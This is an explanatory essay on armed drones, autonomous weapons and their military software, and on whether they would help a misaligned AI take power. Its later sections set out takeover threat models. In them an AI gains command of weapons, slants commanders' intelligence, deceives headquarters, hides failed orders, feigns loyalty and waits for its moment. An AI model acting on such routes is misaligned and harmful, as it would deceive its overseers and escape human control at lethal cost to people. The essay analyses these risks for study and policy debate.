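# Armed drones and military robots as a route to harm caused by AI

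## Armed drones and robots, and where AI sits in them

Armed drones and military robots are uncrewed machines that carry weapons by air, land or sea. People steer most of them from a distance. Armed forces are giving a growing number of them software that can find and attack a target without further instruction. They are also buying software that directs many machines at once or proposes targets to commanders.

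People disagree about whether this makes it easier for AI to do harm on a large scale. Some researchers fear that an AI system with its own aims, or a hacker, could turn these weapons on people. Others think a dangerous AI would have little use for them. Others worry more about the few people who command the weapons, or about mistakes. Some officers and scholars expect autonomous weapons to spare civilians. The disagreement is easier to follow if you know what the software in these machines does and what people still decide.

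### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A legal article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), calls this the predominant view and says the US Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch each use a version of it. The Defense Department's definition is in its Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), which also sets out how the department tests and reviews such weapons.

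A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track candidates, time the shot and steer the final approach. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. The same weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after six tanks already spotted on a road, but autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of that type.

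Writers also sort weapons by a person's role during the attack, using three phrases from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. The two schemes do not always match. A radar-seeking missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot who fires it has picked the target, but nobody supervises it after launch.

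States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In 2011 the British defence ministry described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, seems to require something close to general AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, spent three years in Geneva working on a common text. Their expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the result as a text defining these weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries.

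The chair was more careful, calling the relevant paragraph "a working characterization" in an earlier session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Turkey stated for the record in that session that it understands the paragraph as descriptive. The text covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the operator. The chair explained that the test is a system's capability, regardless of its designers' intent. He also distinguished between a formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of objects from which the system chooses. On that point the Geneva text is close to the American rule.

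Armed drones and robots do not depend on AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include land mines.

### One weapon from launch to strike

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, described a typical case in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider. His example is a loitering munition attacking a Russian tank. Loitering munitions are explosive drones that circle an area, find a target and dive into it.

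The first decisions come long before launch. Engineers collect pictures of one type of tank and train an image classifier on them. A classifier is a program that labels an image, normally with a score for how well the label fits, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the weapon attacks. Later, a commander judges that tanks of this type are lawful targets and that the weapon may hit any it meets in a certain area. An operator then programs the area into the weapon and launches it.

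From here on, the software steers the munition to the area, switches on the seeker (the camera or other sensor that looks for targets) and runs the classifier on one image after another. When an image matches a target, the munition dives. In Horowitz's example, nobody can recall it after launch.

So people chose a kind of object and a place, and the software chose the specific target. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still requires the commander to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm, but the commander has to judge this in advance, before anyone has seen the scene. This is different from a person picking out one tank and the munition waiting for a good moment to strike it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, written before the 2023 revision,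 put such munitions outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

The pilot of a remotely piloted attack drone watches video from its camera, looks for a target, chooses one and steers the drone until impact. Software may steady the aircraft, but the pilot makes every decision about the attack.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. When more missiles approach than people can handle, an operator switches on the automatic mode, and a program picks out the threats and fires. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often automated systems of this kind. These systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* uses a related land weapon, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system, as an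 example of how one weapon can meet several of the American definitions, depending on its mode.

| Step | Loitering munition, autonomous mode | Remotely piloted drone | Phalanx, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when to use it | Commander | Commander | Ship's crew |
| Steering or aiming | Software | Pilot | Software |
| Finding possible targets | Image classifier on board | Pilot watching video | Radar and fixed rules |
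| Choosing the target | Software, within a class that people set | Pilot | Software, within criteria that people set |
| Calling off the attack | Often nobody | Pilot, while the link holds | Ship's crew |

The machine in the last column has as much freedom to choose targets as the one in the first. The risk differs because the Phalanx stays on its ship and fires at things that fly like missiles, while a loitering munition may fly over a road that civilians also use.

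### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands over a radio link. A jammer fills the link's frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. Jammers can also drown out the weak signals from navigation satellites, so the drone can no longer reliably determine its position. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming in Ukraine constantly cut pilots off from their small attack drones.

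One way around radio jamming is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long. Radio noise does not affect the cable, but somebody may cut it. Another is software on the drone that holds the target and completes the approach if the link fails in the last kilometre. In 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this as ordinary practice. He said the software locks on, tracks the target and flies the last metres, and that his unit does not use drones that select and strike without an operator. Drones that use software only for the final approach are semi-autonomous weapons under the American definition, because a person has picked the target.

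A drone that needs no link to a pilot at any stage is a short technical step further. Ukraine's military intelligence has described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports the Ukrainian assessment that the drone probably navigates this way because Ukraine has disrupted satellite navigation so effectively. A drone that can locate itself on a map and recognise a truck has most of what it needs to attack without a pilot. Horowitz concluded in War on the Rocks that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary, because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. Without the link, however, the pilot can't call off an attack.

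### Documented and alleged uses

Nobody disputes that defensive guns and radar-seeking missiles have chosen or homed in on targets without supervision for decades. There is much weaker evidence that weapons have picked out people or vehicles on the ground without supervision.

The usual example of an attack by an autonomous weapon comes from Libya in 2020, though the case does not establish that a weapon there attacked on its own. In March 2021 a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had pursued retreating troops with drones and with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel described the munition as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. Many newspapers took this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel described no particular attack in which software had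 chosen the victim. The maker, STM, said afterwards that an operator has to press the button.

A second claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that two years earlier, ten of his quadcopters had flown three to five kilometres towards the front and then attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could see their video. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) quotes the New Scientist report at length. According to 24tv.ua, the Ukrainians afterwards sent piloted drones to the area, near Bakhmut, which found what Kokhanovskyy summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has released footage, and the army did not repeat the test, because Ukrainian rules in effect reserve the final decision to a person. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals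 eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly treats the story as the manufacturer's assertion, because although he had direct knowledge, he also had a product to sell.

The best-supported case is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to International Business Times, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that people had sent the drone to the neighbourhood and that its software had then selected the target, most likely the propane tanks. They found a small Nvidia computer and no communication antennas on drones from this and other attacks in the region. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*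 (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that the drone hit a wall rather than the tanks.

Wreckage is better evidence than a sales interview, because a drone with no antenna cannot have been flown by radio at the end. However, the investigators belong to one side in the war, and they inferred what the software was aiming at. Campaigners at the Geneva talks in November 2026 summarized the wider picture fairly in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, saying that armed drones have attacked independently in a few instances but that there has been no widespread rollout.

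### How many machines, and whose

Russia and Ukraine are using drones in very large numbers. Reuters cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy some 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year. President Putin said the following month that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The Ukrainian and Russian figures come from the governments themselves, count different things, and are now old. Nearly all such drones have a pilot, so the totals show how many airframes could take new software but give little indication of how many are autonomous today.

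The United States started later. In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that adversaries had made "millions of cheap drones" while bureaucracy held back American forces, and set a goal of dominance in small drones by the end of 2027, as Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025) reported. Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up* reports that the memo also called for every squad to have expendable drones by the end of 2026.

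On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would join 11 existing combatant commands. Ukraine and Russia had already formed drone organisations, as Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a name for commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations.

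The command is still a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create it under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that special powers over budgets and purchasing may require legislation. Vincent writes that the command itself requires statutory authorization. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is weak. If Congress passes no law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the November memo.

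The funding is also uncertain. The Russian outlet Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* puts the effort at $54.6 billion, all of which depends on a budget bill that Defense Daily now describes as apparently at a dead end. Some programmes do not depend on the new command. The Air Force plans at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032, to fly beside crewed fighters, and the services expect to keep operational control of their own machines. The Army has ordered its own command for autonomous systems and wants to prioritise fielding robotic artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing machines by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

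Public figures for China are scarce. Its forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Many of the parts in Russia's V2U drone, from motors to batteries, are Chinese.

Ground robots are much less common than drones. South Korea and Israel have stationary sentry guns, and in December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near Kharkiv using only remotely controlled ground robots and drones, with machine guns on some of the robots. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The American company Foundation was promoting one for military work in 2025, but two legs have no obvious advantage over wheels or rotors for carrying a gun across a field.

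### The layers of software

AI enters a military force at several levels, and a fault or a break-in has different effects at each.

The lowest level is navigation, as in the V2U, which compares camera images with stored photographs. An error here sends one drone to the wrong place. Target recognition comes next and often runs on the same small computer. The MS001, another Russian drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted, carried an Nvidia module capable of 67 trillion operations a second, enough to run a classifier on live video. Developers train these classifiers on thousands of images to recognise broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person".

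Autonomy can also extend from single vehicles to swarms. The drones share their positions and observations and divide up the work by common rules, so that two of them do not chase the same truck and the group carries on after losses. This requires radio links between the drones, which expose the swarm to some of the jamming that autonomy was meant to avoid.

Command-and-control software collects sensor data, assigns tasks and sends orders to many weapons at once. The Pentagon's current project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is the subject of a prize competition worth up to $100 million. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, it is meant to let one operator control many different uncrewed vehicles from different makers. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the sponsoring group when the competition opened, wanted commanders to direct the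 vehicles "through plain language", by voice or text, which software would turn into machine orders. An intruder in this software, or a fault in it, could affect every vehicle on the network.

Decision-support systems propose targets or plans but don't fire weapons. The American Maven Smart System, for example, is a dashboard that combines intelligence from many sources and, Horowitz says, may generate increasingly specific recommendations for commanders. The Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to support battle management and targeting. Its officials insist that a person makes every decision to strike. But according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions a future in which "AI initiates actions with human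 monitoring". This would move people from being in the loop to being on the loop, as those terms are used above.

All of these depend on factories and software suppliers. Two companies are competing to build the airframe for the Air Force's new combat aircraft, and six others write the autonomy software. Drones at war need frequent updates because the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage, and an update may install the same new program on thousands of machines. A fault or breach in a part that many machines share, such as a classifier or a supplier's update server, can disable many of them at once or turn them against their operators, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

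### Narrow programs, general models and the vocabulary of AI risk

A target classifier only assigns labels to pictures. It does not plan or take instructions in ordinary language, and its failures are recognition errors, such as labelling a bus as a military truck. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can take an objective stated in words, break it into steps and operate other programs to carry them out.

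Frontier models run in data centres. During the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use, Horowitz argued that a model available only over a network can hardly control an autonomous weapon, which has to work when the link is down. He also argued that language models were not ready for the task. Both points were about the technology at the time. If he is right, general models are for now used in the upper layers, where they affect weapons by advising people or by passing tasks to command-and-control software.

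The gravest fears about AI concern these general models. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that looks right during training. The model may learn something that earns the reward in training but departs from their intention elsewhere. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. An AI takeover goes further, with AI systems gaining decisive power over people against their will. If a drone hits a bus because its classifier was wrong, that is a lethal malfunction, and none of these terms applies. A takeover would require a system that can plan over a long period and make people comply, and armed machines are one possible means of forcing them to comply.

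## The case that armed robots would help a misaligned AI take power

An AI that tried to take power would at some point meet people who refused to go along with it. Unless it could deceive them indefinitely, it would need force, or a believable threat of force, to overcome them. Some researchers conclude that armies are making a takeover easier by buying weapons that can fight without soldiers. Khursheed and Turner made this case in August 2026 in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*. In outline, the argument runs:

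1. An AI needs physical force to take power over people against their will.
2. In most takeover scenarios the AI has to acquire this force by stealth or conquest, which takes great skill and may alert people.
3. Armed forces are now buying machines that software can direct, and are linking them together, through ordinary procurement.
4. A misaligned AI that ran this software would already have the force that it would otherwise have to acquire.
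5. A less capable AI could therefore succeed.

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that advanced AIs could defeat the world's combined forces if they set out to. The argument about armed robots concerns how capable an AI would have to be to take power, so it matters most for AIs weaker than the ones he describes.

The case depends heavily on robots replacing soldiers. Anyone who wants to turn an ordinary army on its own country needs thousands of people to drive, load, aim and fire, and some of them will refuse or warn others. An AI commanding an ordinary army would have the same difficulty, and would also have to explain who was giving the orders. A fleet of autonomous weapons needs far fewer people, most of them technicians a long way from the target.

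### Weapons in earlier takeover scenarios

Researchers were writing about AI takeovers well before armies began buying drones by the million, and most of them gave weapons a minor part.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as engineering or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Such a system could seek power without hating anyone, because money, computers and weapons are useful for almost any objective, and people who might switch the system off are an obstacle to achieving it.

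Weapons appear several times in Carlsmith's list of things that could help a misaligned AI gain power. He counts weapons systems and drones as automated infrastructure, along with factories and electrical grids, and thinks an AI could control such things much more easily than anything that needs human labour. To get people to work for it, an AI would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them. He also lists advanced weaponry among the technologies an AI might develop to gain power, and includes armed drones and robots with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as means of destruction.

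Carlsmith also describes how weapons could help an AI that could not win a war. If the AI controlled enough weapons, fighting it might be so destructive that people would let it keep some of the power it had taken.

He did not think an AI was certain to succeed. He expected people to monitor weapons systems, among other places, which would make it harder for an AI to prepare in secret. He also thought that an AI might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. In 2021 he put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly an event that ruins most of humanity's future prospects, at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. The estimate covers every means an AI might use, so it doesn't measure how much armed robots add to the risk.

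In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) imagined a world in which AIs run factories and data centres, write most code and "would fight a war". They also do most of the monitoring and law enforcement, because events move too fast for people. A single misbehaving AI would be a minor problem in this world, because the others could stop or report it. The danger is that all the most advanced AIs could have the same flaw, for instance because developers trained them in the same way.

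Christiano compared the result to a revolt or a coup. Each AI does best by doing what it expects the others to do, whether that is staying loyal or rebelling. A shock could tip the whole group into rebellion. His main example was a war, which would make it harder for people to notice trouble and intervene. The more easily AIs could win together, the fewer of them would have to rebel before the rest followed. Arming AIs makes it easier for them to win, so on this account it also makes their good behaviour less stable.

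He called these outcomes plausible but not very likely, putting their probability at "tens of percent". He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on them at once, but AI had far less military hardware to direct then.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how a government might hand that hardware over. Its misaligned model, Agent-4, belongs to an invented American company and does not try to escape from its data centre. As long as it looks loyal, people will trust it with more, including the design of its successor. Officials worry instead that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary, and they agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

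In the summary of *AI 2027*, the government then deploys the company's AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers, because it performs extremely well on tests and because China is racing to catch up. The AI cites the race to argue for even wider deployment, which most officials already wanted. A rapid build-up of robots follows.

Armed drones play a minor part in some AI takeover scenarios. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, quotes a scenario in which biological weapons kill most people within hours and drones kill the few survivors. Buterin doubts that the AI would win so easily, particularly if more than one side had advanced AI. Drones also come late in the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*. An AI that already runs everything shows people false information on their screens, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian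 technicians, and people lose control before any violence begins. The AI could then kill them in several ways, including with military drones.

These stories make it plausible that governments would willingly give an AI power. They are much weaker evidence that the AI would need armed robots, since in each story it could have used something else at the end. Robots would matter more to an AI that could not design a plague or deceive a whole government.

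### How an AI could come to direct the weapons

A misaligned AI could already command weapons when it turned on people, be given command in a crisis, or influence the people in command. The argument is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

An AI could already be in command only if armed forces had built a general model into their command-and-control software. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to several developers of large language models, at first to give officers chatbots for administrative work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, writes that the technology has since been shifting towards command-and-control decisions.

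An AI in this position would hold valid credentials, so the weapons would accept its orders as genuine and it would not have to break into any system. It would still need either permission to order attacks without a person's approval or a way to pass off its orders as approved. Armed robots matter most on this route, because the AI needs little except robots that carry out its orders.

A government might refuse that permission in peacetime and grant it during a war. Crews already do this on a small scale when they switch a Phalanx gun to automatic mode under heavy attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he fears a much larger version, a tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond and armies take them out of the loop altogether. He said nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at that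 speed.

*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that, beyond 2030, AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any military that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. No war has tested this forecast, but a government could act on it even if it were wrong. AI-safety researchers have illustrated the temptation with a hypothetical government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if it automates further, and a 99% chance of losing the war if it does not. It may well accept the 10% risk, and its enemy may reason the same way.

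An AI given command in this way would only have had to perform well beforehand. Its commanders would also be giving it command when they had the least time to check its motives.

Influencing commanders would require less formal authority and more skill. A decision-support system chooses which reports reach a general, ranks targets and predicts what the enemy will do next. If it were misaligned, it could slant the selection of reports, the rankings and the predictions while people still gave every order. In *AI 2027*, the AI relies heavily on this kind of persuasion.

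A misaligned AI could use human troops by deceiving a general, but the troops might discover the deception. A crew ordered to destroy an enemy convoy may notice that it consists of buses and call headquarters. An autonomous munition attacks if its classifier finds a match. With robots, the AI would have to deceive only the headquarters. It also might not need the whole force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mostly about people seizing power, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

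### Smaller wars

Most writing on advanced AI and war concerns the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether other wars, including civil and proxy wars, also deserve attention. Such wars are common. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. One of its three hypotheses is that these wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI, and it describes three ways this could happen.

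First, a government that is short of time and troops may feel pressure to deploy an AI before anyone has checked it properly, especially if safety measures make it slower or less capable. How much this matters depends on how much speed or capability those measures would sacrifice. Armies also want weapons that behave predictably, which should make them more careful.

Long wars may also lead states to let AIs do more. As a state loses officials and officers, it may use AI in their place for intelligence, coordination and decisions. A misaligned system would then have more information and more freedom to pursue its own aims. Kempkey and her co-authors think this effect could be small, or even reverse, if the AI assists people who remain in charge.

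Finally, war makes failures harder to detect and stop. Commanders who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage may rush into steps they can't easily undo. Interactions among many different AIs and people also make it harder to predict a failure, trace its cause and intervene. However, AI monitoring and open-source intelligence may make some problems easier to see.

Kempkey and colleagues broke the risks of great-power war and terrorism into factors and judged how smaller wars would change each one. They did not attempt this for loss of control, because they thought the numbers would seem more precise than they were. They call the loss-of-control hypothesis the "most speculative" of the three and recommend further work on it. It also depends on the warring parties getting highly capable AI, perhaps through an arms race or models that developers release for anyone to run.

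The paper is therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to look for. It also shows that the crisis route does not require a superpower. A medium-sized country that is losing a war may have stronger reasons than the United States to let an AI take over part of its command, and fewer experts to supervise it.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what armed robots would change. For an AI to take power by force, it has to try, it has to obtain force, and the force has to be enough. The chance of all three is

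P(takeover by force) = P(tries) × P(obtains force, if it tries) × P(force suffices, if it obtains it)

Every number below is invented. Suppose first that armies have few weapons that software can direct. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that some AI tries to take over, a 5% chance that it then obtains substantial force, and a 40% chance that this force is enough. The chance that an AI takes over by force is then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

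Suppose that armies buy large numbers of autonomous weapons and connect them to shared software, and that this raises the chance of obtaining force from 5% to 25%. If nothing else changes, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 1%. The table adds some variations.

| Invented case | Tries | Obtains force | Force suffices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable AI, few autonomous weapons | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
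| Moderately capable AI, many autonomous weapons | 10% | 25% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Many autonomous weapons, and better odds encourage an attempt | 15% | 25% | 40% | 1.5% |
| Many autonomous weapons, but other forces can fight back with their own | 10% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Extremely capable AI, few autonomous weapons | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Extremely capable AI, many autonomous weapons | 10% | 95% | 90% | 8.6% |

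Deployment mainly changes the chance of obtaining force, but it may also affect the other two factors. Carlsmith assumes in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that an AI rationally attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. Weapons that the AI could obtain improve that chance, so they could make an attempt more likely. But if armed robots belong to many armies that use different software, an AI that controls some of them may have to fight the rest.

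The extra weapons make almost no difference to an extremely capable AI, because it could obtain force in some other way. They matter most to an AI that is capable enough to use them but still needs them. How much they add to the overall danger therefore depends on how long AI development stays in that range of capability, and on whether a misaligned AI would act then or wait until it was stronger.

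Carlsmith warned that multiplying probabilities in this way is prone to bias. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they may treat the factors as more independent than they are. For example, an AI devious enough to attempt a takeover is probably also better than average at obtaining force. The product also leaves out takeovers without force, such as a gradual transfer of power that nobody resists.

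### Would the AI be general enough to want power?

If the first factor is zero, the other two don't matter. That factor is the weakest point in the argument, because the software in today's weapons has no aims that would lead it to seek power.

Today's target classifiers and rule-based guns don't have all three of Carlsmith's properties, because they don't make plans or understand their own situation. Even if an army bought ten million drones that ran such software, the software on board would not try to take power.

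So the argument can apply only to the software that directs the weapons, and not to all of that. A language model that turns a commander's spoken instructions into orders for vehicles has broad knowledge, but it finishes each task in seconds. Carlsmith thought that an AI with short-term objectives would have less reason to seek power, since power usually takes time to become useful. An AI that plans a campaign over several weeks, assigns forces and adjusts to the enemy is much closer to what he had in mind. By this test, the length of the tasks and the breadth of the AI's authority matter more than the number of drones.

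Even an AI with all three properties might not seek power. Carlsmith was broadly sympathetic to the view that it would if its objectives were bad enough, but he listed this step among those where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. He compared AIs to people, hardly any of whom spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, an AI that behaves well with little authority may behave differently when it has an army within reach, and tests that give it little authority would not reveal this.

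Supporters of the argument can answer the objection that weapon software is too narrow by saying that a general AI elsewhere could break into the weapons, however simple the software on board. This reply depends on how easy the weapons are to hijack, and it loses the original argument's main advantage, which was that the AI would not have to acquire force by stealth.

The other reply is that people can lose control even if no AI seeks power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, this requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. People can lose control if AI disrupts that loop, even if the AI gains no control itself and is far below superintelligence. If a general's drones keep attacking after a ceasefire because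 jamming blocks the order to stop, he has lost control in this sense, though nobody else has gained it.

This is a real danger, but it does not support the takeover argument. Chin and colleagues use a broader idea of lost control that includes ordinary breakdowns, and a breakdown does not put an AI in power. A takeover would require somebody to give a general-purpose model wide and lasting authority over weapons. Pentagon officials say that people still decide on every strike. If so, giving a model that authority is a possible next step for armies, which is a reason to watch the command software more closely than the drones.

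### Early warnings, and a test for governments

People might still notice the danger in time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains that writers on AI risk call an event a warning shot if it convinces society of the danger, often by doing harm well short of extinction. Carlsmith expected some warning shots from weaker systems, because they would misbehave where people could catch them. He also expected warnings to become rarer as systems improved, since a more capable AI can better predict what people will detect. Christiano added that punishing an AI for small offences could teach it that only a very large one is worth attempting.

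Khursheed and Turner argue that classification would hide early warnings in military systems. If a planning model concealed a failed order from its operators during an exercise, the armed forces would have good reasons to keep this secret, because disclosing it would reveal a weakness to enemies. But outside researchers and other armies using a similar model would then learn nothing from the incident.

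Secrecy would not hide everything, because companies and universities also study general models. Christiano thought that if the problem was real, clear evidence would probably emerge from experiments first. But civilian researchers can't easily observe how a model behaves when it has live weapons and a real enemy, and those observations matter most if behaviour depends on how much power is within reach.

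Some campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons see these weapons as an early test of whether states can restrain dangerous AI. Governments would face many of the same difficulties with general AI that surpasses people: rivals fear falling behind, armed forces want the technology, much of the work is secret and nobody can fully predict how the systems will behave. The campaigners argue that autonomous weapons should be the easier case, because the public dislikes them and most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them. An agreement on these weapons would give governments practice and set a precedent for restraining more general AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a related case to their colleagues in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They think their colleagues' focus on superintelligence may leave nearer military dangers unaddressed.

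Critics doubt that lessons from limiting AI weapons would carry over to governing advanced AI. They question whether the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, has taught anyone anything about that task. One critic also predicted that limits on AI weapons would become harder to agree on as the weapons proved more useful in battle. The war in Ukraine has since made them more useful, so agreeing on limits is a harder test now than when campaigners proposed it.

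Failure would also be hard to interpret. A government may refuse to give up autonomous drones because it thinks it can control them and needs them to survive a war. That would be discouraging, but the same government might still accept limits on an AI that it believed could overthrow it.

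## The case that a dangerous AI would not need armed robots

Other writers think a lack of weapons would not hold back a dangerous AI. They argue that an AI able to outwit governments would find a way to overpower them even if no army had bought robots. In their view, the danger depends on how well the AI plans and persuades, and on how many copies of it are running.

People who argue that a dangerous AI would not need armed robots differ in how capable they imagine the AI to be. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Karnofsky applies the argument to AIs no more capable than people.

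### Bostrom's six advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
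- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance, among other things
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom calls these superpowers. An AI has one only if it is substantially better at that kind of task than the rest of civilisation combined. It need not start with all six, because an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself the others. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only when its plan is ready. Bostrom lists military force as something the AI could invent, so it would have little reason to wait for an army to buy drones.

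The list does not show that such an AI is possible, or that intelligence brings this much power. Bostrom argued that in human history, a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people an enormous advantage over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such advantage. Bostrom expected the relation between a superintelligent computer and people to be like that between people and mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

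### Working through people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, go further than Bostrom. In their 2025 book, they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about how an AI could beat humanity in a fight.

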